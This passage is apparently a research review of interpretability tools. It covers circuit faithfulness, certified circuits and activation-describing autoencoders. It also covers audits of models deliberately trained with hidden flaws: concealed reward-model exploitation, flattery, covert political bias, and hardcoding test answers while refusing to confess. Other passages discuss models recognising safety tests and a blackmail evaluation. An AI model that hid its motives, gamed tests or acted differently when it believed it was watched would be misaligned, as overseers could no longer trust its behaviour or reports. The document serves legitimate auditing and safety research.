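Even with better scoring, circuits differed between wordings of the same task. For choosing singular or plural verbs, GPT-2 Small's circuits fell into two groups of templates, with large overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits for the name task also depended on the template. Since a task can have endless templates, Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. In one case, they took a circuit meant to encourage plural verbs from one prompt and used it to edit the model on another, and the model favoured singular verbs.

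A search can also merge separate mechanisms without lowering the score. Rai and colleagues mixed the name task with sequence completion and looked for one circuit in GPT-2 Small:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on names | Faithfulness on sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequences only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, but the mixed circuit does as well on each task as the circuit built for that task. In the mixed circuit, 98% of the edges came from one or both of the single-task circuits. Someone who saw only the last row could easily believe the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

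Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each, then finding a circuit for each group. In the seven pairs with no transfer, the grouping mostly separated the two versions without using their labels. But the circuits clearly divided the prompts between them in only four of the seven pairs, and random groups showed a boundary in two, so the groups are suggestions to test.

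### What two certificates guarantee

Two methods from 2026 replace some of this uncertainty with mathematical guarantees, one about the stability of the circuit and the other about the precision of its score.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeat the search on many random subsets of the discovery data:

1. Delete each prompt with probability p.
2. Search for a circuit using the prompts that remain.
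3. Repeat, and count how often each component appears.
4. Keep a component that appears in more than a share τ of the runs, reject one that is absent from more than a share τ, and leave the rest undecided.

With a chosen level of confidence, no decision to keep or reject a component would flip if someone added, removed or replaced up to r prompts, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

A run deletes all r changed prompts with probability pʳ, in which case the changes have no effect on it. The changes can therefore lower a component's share of the runs by at most 1 − pʳ. If that share starts above τ, it stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5. Solving this inequality for r gives the formula.

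With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. With 600 prompts, each run uses about 60, and the guarantee covers changes to five prompts. With p = 0.5, r is 0, so useful guarantees require deleting most of the data in every run.

On language tasks, including the Mary-and-John one, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. But a stable circuit can still be wrong. If every sentence used to find the circuit mentions Mary first, a component that works only for that order can appear in every run and pass certification. The certification covers only up to five changes to those sentences, so it doesn't cover rewriting all 600 to put John first.

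*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) puts error bounds on a score. The analyst first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, then samples from both. Each run's score must lie between 0 and 1, and the method bounds the average score. Analysts often check results during a test and stop when they look good, which invalidates an ordinary margin of error. Asiaee's bounds stay valid however often the analyst checks.

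This protection widens a simple bound. For 2,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.030 if the analyst fixes the number of runs in advance, and about 0.070 if the bound must hold after every run. A second type of bound, which is narrower when scores vary little, reduced the margin to about 0.005 on the name task.

Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads by copying each circuit's activations from a normal sentence into a run on an altered one. All the circuits recovered 0.959 to 0.972 of the score. The 3-head circuit passed a threshold of 0.90 after 110 runs, and the 13-head circuit passed it after 102. So a precise score did little to show which circuit was the better explanation.

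The small circuit probably does well because it consists of name movers. Their activations in the normal sentence already contain the earlier heads' results, so copying the activations copies those results too. The score would be high even if the account of the earlier heads were wrong. Disabling everything outside the circuit, as Wang and colleagues did, also tests those earlier steps.

Keeping scores between 0 and 1 can also hide errors. In the earlier example, the method would count −20% and 220% as 0% and 100%, for an average of 50%. That exposes the wrong answers but treats 220% as perfect. The guarantee applies only to the stated interventions. In a small image classifier, a simplified version of the network agreed with the original 94% to 99% of the time when the test swapped each unit with a probability of up to 20%, but only 67% of the time at 50%. Asiaee notes that the method can't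 establish whether an explanation captures the model's causal structure.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a precise score on well-chosen prompts, more than one explanation may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate circuit. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour with no error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* also found structurally different small circuits that were faithful on the same task, this time in real language models. These alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

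This might matter little if the circuits were different descriptions of one process. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that circuits with different parts can perform the same computation. Mahale tested this by checking whether circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

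That evidence is weaker than it looks, because inaccurate circuits can disagree even if the model has only one mechanism. A third of Mahale's circuits had 10 of the model's 32,491 edges, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, which is close to guessing between two names. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts. Their kappa was still below 0.05, but this reflects only the few prompts they got wrong.

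Completeness tests can separate some of the possibilities. Suppose two circuits with no shared components are equally faithful. If removing either circuit alone leaves the behaviour intact but removing both stops it, the two are backups for each other, and a full explanation has to include both. If removing the first circuit alone stops the behaviour, the second can't replace it in the full model, even if it scores well when the analyst holds everything else at average values. The analyst can then look for prompts on which the remaining candidates predict different answers, such as sentences that also mention Mary twice.

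## Testing explanations against known answers

Two explanations can pass the same controls and interventions and still disagree. Researchers can resolve the disagreement if they know the right answer in advance. To do this, they can either plant a flaw in a model and see whether investigators find it, or edit a prompt and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

In both cases, a correct answer doesn't prove that a tool helped, because a good investigator might have found it anyway. The comparison has to be with equally able investigators who lack the tool:

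uplift = score with the tool − score without it

If investigators find 60% of planted flaws with a tool and 55% without it, the tool adds only 5 percentage points. The investigators are now often language models, because people can't audit the same model again once they know its flaw.

### Tools that describe activations in words

Recent tests have concentrated on three tools:

- **Sparse autoencoders**, which list the features active at a token, each with its label.
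- **Activation oracles**, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested.
- **Natural-language autoencoders**, which describe an activation in free text without needing a question.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build the third tool from two copies of the model under study:

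1. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The other copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, and it teaches the second copy to reconstruct better.

The rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals. This score can also be high when the tool is wrong, because nothing in the training requires a description to be true. Copying out the model's input could also produce a good reconstruction. The descriptions do contain false statements. One attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that did not include them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes that recur across several tokens more than single details.

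Better reconstruction doesn't always make the tool more useful either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained such autoencoders on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps and tested them during training. After the first 100 steps, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how the model might have solved a maths problem and when a book was written. A developer who kept the version with the best reconstruction would have lost some of the information an auditor needs.

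### Audits of models with planted flaws

A model organism is a model that researchers trained to have a known flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. It had learned from fictional research documents that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, share 52 biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

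The auditor was another Claude model that could talk to the target. To win, it had to do more than list the target's odd habits; it had to discover that the target knew they exploited errors in reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the new tool won 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any of the target's training data. Auditors without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

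In earlier work, a sparse autoencoder helped with this target only when its training data included the fictional documents, so it may have worked as a search engine for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by training both tools on generic text. But their natural-language autoencoder started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained some information about the documents.

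The uplift also depended on the set-up. When auditors could search the pretraining data, which contained the fictional documents, searching alone worked well and the tool added nothing. The output of an autoencoder built for a later layer contained no mention of reward models. At a 13% success rate, ten independent audits would include at least one correct report about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but someone would still have to recognise which one was correct.

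In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested more tools on more flaws. They trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods. One had the models imitate evasive answers, and the other also penalised confessions.

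The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one additional tool. It finished with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. Each tool had 16 runs on each model. These are success rates across all the models:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with another model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
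| Having the target write the user's messages, in varied contexts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, in varied contexts | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not read activations. Five others did read or edit them: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which turns an activation into predictions of the next token. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

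| How the behaviour was planted | How the model learned not to confess | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Penalty for confessing | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Penalty for confessing | −3.8 points |

Investigators did better without interpretability tools on the two kinds of model in the last rows, but a team that tested only on the first kind would conclude that the tools help.

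The choice of comparison also matters in single cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the tools without access to activations each reached 15, so the oracle's result is not strong evidence in its favour.

A tool can lower the success rate by distracting the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time investigating these. In other runs, the investigator failed to use helpful evidence from the tool. One model cheated on coding problems by writing the tests' expected answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder listed a feature about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Uplift therefore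 measures a tool and an investigator together, and a more capable investigator might get more from the same output.

### Easy and hard ways to plant a flaw

AuditBench varied the training method, but some of its models showed their behaviour more strongly than others, which could also affect how easy they were to audit. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in two small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the amount of training so that different versions showed the same quirk about equally often.

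They then ran an activation oracle on prompts unrelated to the quirk. A language model that didn't know the quirk had to identify it from the oracle's answers:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average across methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the quirk mixed into the model's original preference training | 10.8% |
| Imitating the outputs of a model with the quirk | 16.3% |
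| Imitating a model that had learned the quirk from preferences | 5.6% |

Preference training rewards a model for favouring one answer in a pair over the other. Of these methods, mixing the quirk into that stage most closely resembles how a real flaw might arise, and it made the quirk much harder to find than the average method did. Retraining one set of models with the data in a different order changed little, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

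Even these figures may be too high for real audits, because the oracle read the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's, and the developer of a new model may have no clean version to compare it with. The models also have only about a billion parameters and the quirks are trivial, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing a tool on models that were made by many methods, including imitation, and that show the flaw equally strongly.

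### Measured answers from prompt edits

Researchers can also take something odd that an ordinary model already does, instead of planting a flaw, and find its cause by experiment. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed judging explanations of such behaviour by whether they let someone predict what the model will do when the input changes, a property called counterfactual simulatability. To measure how much an explanation improves these predictions, researchers also need predictions made without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes this comparison for models' explanations of their own behaviour, using both people and language models as predictors.

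Earlier tests mostly relied on hints that researchers had put in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that finds behaviours in ordinary use. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually said the range was 2 to 9. Its mistake could have come from the surrounding code, weak arithmetic or the misleading names "max" and "min".

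CHIVE investigates such cases in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour and stays fixed from then on.
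3. **Investigate.** An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers, and has a separate model apply the yes-or-no question to each one.
4. **Verify.** Independent judges score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE discards the weakly supported cases.

Gemma made the randomNum mistake in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. Showing the function without the surrounding code made almost no difference.

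The agent's written explanation may be incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results as known answers. For each behaviour, they convert up to four experiments into claims that a certain edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They drop claims where the change fell in between.

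An edit would rarely pass the 50-point threshold by chance. If the real rate is 50% both before and after an edit, the difference between two batches of 30 answers has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.25/30), or 12.9 points. A 50-point change would be almost four standard deviations from zero. The false claims are also plausible, since the agent had thought each of those edits worth testing.

Further filters removed claims with vague causes, results that another agent couldn't reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

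### No uplift over reading the transcript

A predictor, which is another language model, then reads the original conversation and one claim, and gives the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also use one of the three tools up to five times. They can read Gemma's activations but not change them, and they can't edit the prompt, since that would amount to running the experiment. These are the AUROC scores for three predictors:

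| What the predictor has | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. Opus scored 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder, but it could do as well from the transcript alone, so seeing only that score could lead a reader to think the tool works.

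Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn the result by varying the number of tool calls and tokens, having another model spend a night improving the instructions, and restoring the claims that the filters had removed. They also repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning. None of this produced any uplift. Across the settings they tried with Opus, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero.

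The tools did change individual predictions. In one case, Gemma recommended a language model for a chatbot even though that model can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate how likely Gemma was to change its recommendation if told that the chatbot must reply in natural language. It lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25 because the autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma represented the model's limitation. It was right to do so, since Gemma's recommendation didn't change.

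In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different tool. A predictor with just the transcript noticed this and gave a 0.56 probability that changing the default would affect Gemma's behaviour. A predictor that also had the autoencoder's descriptions gave a probability of only 0.32, because the descriptions mentioned famous streamers and xqc is one. When the default was changed, Gemma stopped looking up xqc.

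The natural-language autoencoder made Opus more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

### Why the same tools help in one test and not the other

A planted flaw often shows up in the activations as a concept that doesn't belong there. "Taboo" models, for example, learn to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An investigator can look for a concept that is active at the start of the model's reply but appears nowhere in the conversation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested 12 such models, and the descriptions of their activations included the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the word for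 most of their taboo models by describing how the activations differed from those of the original model.

In CHIVE, the transcript usually contains the cause. For example, the transcript with Gemma's mistake also contains the names "max" and "min", and the predictor only needs to determine whether the names led to the mistake. The tools' outputs rarely include this information. Karvonen and colleagues searched the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement of the cause for only three. Vaguer clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

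Bazzani and Mossing found a similar split within a single tool. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the autoencoder's description whether the mark had misled Qwen. Their improvements to the autoencoder raised most other scores but not the score on this test. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also consider that the information may be there but current tools don't bring it out, or that finding it may require tracing the model's weights and circuits.

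A tool's usefulness also depends on the investigator's ability. Qwen was better at judging a writer's native language, or the period of a book, from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen with the text alone. A tool can therefore help a weak investigator and add nothing for a strong one. The investigator's ability can't fully explain the difference between the tests, though, because the hidden-motive audit also used an auditor much more capable than its target.

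It is also unclear how much room for improvement CHIVE leaves, because nobody knows how high a score is possible without running the experiments. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on almost 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and the trained model only matched Opus reading the transcript.

### Claims about what a model believed

Developers' safety reports use these tools on harder questions than CHIVE does. Most behaviours in CHIVE are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story, while a safety report may describe a model writing code to fool a grader. Karvonen and colleagues think more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer representations, which would suit the tools better. Investigators also tend to report unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in CHIVE.

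The reports also often make claims about what a model believed, such as that it knew its code was concealing misbehaviour, rather than about what it would do if the prompt were edited. But claims about belief often imply a prediction about behaviour. For example, saying that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a permission is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it otherwise. The CHIVE result is relevant to that implied prediction.

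Prompt edits can't easily test some of these predictions. Samuel Marks, a co-author of the study, calls CHIVE a fair test in a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. He says the result lowered his opinion of the tools, but he expects them to be most useful where behaviour is hard to test. His example is a model that avoids seriously harming someone only because it recognises a safety test. To check this with prompts, researchers would need a convincing scenario in which the model could kill a person.

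Researchers may know which way a reading of a model's belief should move even when they don't know its correct value. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried three changes that should affect whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. They compared tests with real use, steered the model's activations, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The autoencoder's readings generally moved as expected. They indicated suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in under 1% of real conversations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), though critical, accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use.

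The percentages are less informative. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the autoencoder detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. Even if the autoencoder detected suspicion correctly, that would not show that the suspicion changed what the model did.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that their result neither validates nor invalidates the use of these tools in safety reports. Until the tools do better on tests like CHIVE, the researchers advise treating causal claims based on tool outputs as suggestive evidence only, and confirming them with interventions where possible.

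They also point out that most case studies in these reports lack a transcript-only comparison. To see what difference one might make, they took four published discoveries from the natural-language autoencoder study, including why Claude sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The autoencoder may still have helped confirm those causes, but a report would need to separate what the transcript suggested from what could be learned only from the tool.

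## Which tests have predicted performance on new data

A team choosing between several tools needs to know which of the earlier tests predict how well a tool will do on data that hasn't been collected yet. Researchers can find out by checking, once new data is collected, whether each test's results predicted the tools' performance on it.

### Scoring a measure as a forecast

1. Take several tools built for the same purpose.
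2. Compute the measure for each tool, using only data available before the shift.
3. Rank the tools by that measure.
4. Collect labelled data from a new source and score every tool on it.
5. Count how many pairs of tools the measure put in the right order.

Four probes make six pairs, and a worthless measure would get about three of them right.

Few studies of interpretability tools have used this design. It requires several tools, several shifts and labels for the new data, but many papers introduce only one tool, which leaves nothing to rank. Habit is another reason. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, point out that researchers often test an explanation by predicting the effect of an intervention, but rarely by predicting the model's output on unseen inputs. Lee and colleagues call detecting generalisation failures a significant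 challenge for current interpretability.

Held-out accuracy has the longest record as a predictor of performance on new data, and that record is mixed. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of input for uncertainty probes on seven datasets. Raw activations and attention patterns were hard to beat on the dataset used for training, but their lead narrowed on other datasets, where several compressed summaries lost less performance. Replacing linear probes with neural networks generally made transfer worse. Srey, Wu and colleagues advise against choosing a probe only by its score on data like its training data.

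### Predicting mistakes from causal features

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether a causal test better predicts a tool's performance on new data. Their tools predict whether a model's answer is right. If a tool reads directions that the model uses to solve the task, it should keep working when irrelevant details of the prompt change.

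One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. A model could solve it by checking that the price is above the lower limit, checking that it is below the upper one, and combining the results. Their first method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model has computed such an intermediate result:

1. Use distributed alignment search on familiar prompts to find the directions that hold the intermediate result.
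2. Run the model on the new prompt and record its activation along those directions.
3. Copy that part of the activation into runs on k other prompts, all of which the model answered correctly.
4. Count how many of the edited runs give the answer that the algorithm predicts. If the intermediate result settles the answer by itself, this is the answer the model gave to the new prompt.

The score is

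score = edited runs with the predicted answer / k

Suppose k is 16. If 15 of the 16 edited runs give the predicted answer, the score is 0.94, and the model's answer to the new prompt is probably right. If only nine do, the score is 0.56. The copied activation then holds no clear value, which suggests that the model did not do that step properly.

The second method, value probing, avoids the extra runs:

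1. Find the same directions.
2. Train a classifier to read the intermediate result from them, using only prompts that the model answered correctly.
3. Apply it to the new prompt, and take the probability of its most likely value as the score.

The score is the probability the classifier gives its most likely class. It is 0.97 if the classifier gives "above the limit" a probability of 0.97, and 0.55 if the classifier is split 0.55 to 0.45. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, whereas an ordinary correctness probe learns from answers labelled right or wrong.

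Huang and colleagues tested these methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with five tasks and two shifts for each. The shifts changed details such as the wording while leaving the task the same, and the researchers kept only shifts that lowered the model's accuracy. This table gives the AUROC for one shift per task. The first column of scores uses the best of four versions of output confidence:

| Task and change | Output confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal directions | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
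|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Mary-and-John sentences, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, reworded template | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

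Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten shifts and improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was much less consistent.

That 13.84% combines the effect of better features with the effect of a different method. Comparing the two probe columns isolates the effect of the features, since both probes learn from right and wrong answers in the same way and differ only in their inputs. The two probes had identical held-out scores, 0.955 on the price task and 0.895 on the fact-recall task. Under each of the four shifts to those tasks, the probe on causal directions scored 0.02 to 0.10 higher than the other. The causal test therefore identified the better probe where held-out accuracy was tied. Averaged over all ten shifts, the causal probe scored 0.78 and the other 0.71.

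The method depends on knowing roughly how the model solves the task. It had little advantage on the multiple-choice exam, where the questions range from law to algebra and the only known mechanism is the one for choosing an option. The shifts also left the correct algorithm unchanged, which favours a predictor built on that algorithm.

### The same methods on code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tried both methods on a harder problem. A model writes a program and then answers yes or no when asked whether the program is correct. The predictor has to tell whether that answer is right, as determined by the benchmark's tests. Such a predictor would be useful because the two models studied, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, judged their own code with a balanced accuracy of only 57% to 74%.

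The researchers used distributed alignment search to find six directions that control the verdict. They trained predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on another, with no problem appearing in both sets. These are the average AUROC scores:

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
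| Output confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe on the full activation | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

On Qwen3-Coder, the three trained predictors performed almost equally well before the shift, and the two causal ones did better after it. Value probing beat the best non-causal predictor for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. Value probes on six random directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61, so the choice of directions mattered. But copying activations into other runs predicted no better than reading them.

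The causal predictors led mainly because they were better at identifying problems on which the model judges badly. The model wrote ten programs per problem, and when Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on the same problem, all three trained predictors scored about 0.62. The causal predictors would therefore help a team decide which problems need testing, but not which of the ten programs to keep.

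On gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead of the best alternative. The advantage also did not carry over to a different benchmark. When the researchers trained on LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and tested on BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries), every trained predictor for Qwen3-Coder scored between 0.45 and 0.49, while output confidence scored 0.55. When they swapped the two benchmarks, the causal predictors scored 0.68 and 0.70, compared with 0.67 for confidence and 0.52 for the full probe. The causal predictors also had no advantage in predicting the correctness of the program itself instead of the verdict.

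The published averages also let us check how well held-out AUROC forecasts the ranking of predictors on new data. It ordered 9 of 12 pairs of predictors correctly when the language changed, with one tie, but only 12 of 24 when the benchmark changed, which is no better than chance. For gpt-oss trained on LiveCodeBench, the order almost completely reversed, with the full probe falling from first (0.829) to last (0.478). Some of the other differences are too small to be reliable, so these counts are only a rough guide.

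### Controlling a verdict and knowing whether it is right

Interchange accuracy was no better as a guide for choosing directions. At some layers of gpt-oss, copying the directions nearly always transferred the verdict (interchange accuracy of 0.91 to 0.95), but value probes on those directions scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than probes on random directions. At two earlier layers, interchange accuracy was just 0.54 to 0.64, but the probes scored 0.56 to 0.68.

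A direction can control a model's verdict without containing information about whether the verdict is right. Suppose a model gives 60 right verdicts and 40 wrong ones, and an analyst copies each into 16 other runs. If the model stores every verdict as an equally firm yes or no, each might copy successfully into 15 of the 16 runs. The interchange accuracy is then 94%, but all 100 verdicts get the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

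The stored value can predict mistakes only if it is weaker when the verdict is wrong. If wrong verdicts carried over in only ten of 16 runs, for example, the AUROC would be 1. But Campos and colleagues trained the search for directions only on programs that the model had judged correctly. The search could reach 94% on those programs whether or not the stored value was weaker for wrong verdicts, so it would not favour directions with this difference.

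Huang and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. On familiar data, directions with higher interchange accuracy generally gave better predictions, but the relationship disappeared as interchange accuracy approached 1. Some directions in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes those early results easily even when its final answer is wrong. A team should therefore choose between directions by how well they predict mistakes on separate data, as both studies recommend.

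### Forecasts from patterns with the wrong causal role

A pattern can also predict well but fail a causal test. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string labelled true had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every string labelled false had neither property. A model could therefore learn either to count brackets or to check nesting. All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on held-out strings.

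The new strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, such as "))((". A model answers true for these strings if it only counts brackets and false if it checks nesting. Held-out accuracy doesn't predict which answer a model will give.

Attention patterns predicted performance on new data in two experiments. In the first, some models had attention heads that distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Models whose heads did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new ones. In the second, 79 models learned to turn statements into questions, and a similar attention pattern predicted which grammatical rule they would follow on new sentences.

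Li and colleagues then removed these patterns by making the bracket models attend equally to all earlier positions. Doing this to one of the two main kinds of head made the models follow the nesting rule more often. Those heads had therefore made the models less likely to follow the rule, even though their patterns predicted that the models would follow it. An analyst who kept only patterns that passed a necessity test would have discarded a useful predictor.

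The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but substantially changed behaviour on the new strings, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. The models may have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar inputs. A null result from an intervention on the original data is therefore weak evidence about its effect on other data.

These models are tiny, and the tasks are artificial. The forecast also came from comparing hundreds of models, so the same method can't be used on a single large model.

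### Similarity between truth probes

Another approach compares the directions of two probes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes for Llama 3.3 70B on different kinds of statement, including definitions, facts about the world and facts about fiction. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on. Most transferred well to the other kinds but were near chance at detecting sycophantic lies.

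If a is the probe to be tested and b is a probe trained on the new data, the measure is

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the new data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. Ordinary cosine similarity leaves out Σ and can mislead when the activations barely vary in some directions. Suppose a = (1, 5) and b = (1, −5), and the two numbers in the activation are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine is −0.92, which suggests that the probes give nearly opposite scores. The adjusted similarity is 0.995, because the second number hardly changes and the probes score almost every example alike.

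Across pairs of datasets, the adjusted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. However, the directions that transferred most widely were not the best for steering the model. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, steering along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the general direction reduced it. A causal test on factual questions would therefore have favoured the narrower directions.

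Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the result to three models and 24 datasets, where the share of variation never fell below 93%, and explained it mathematically. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores on the two classes of new data, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the scores are normally distributed, the classes are equally common and the best possible probe separates them well, then

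AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

similarity ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

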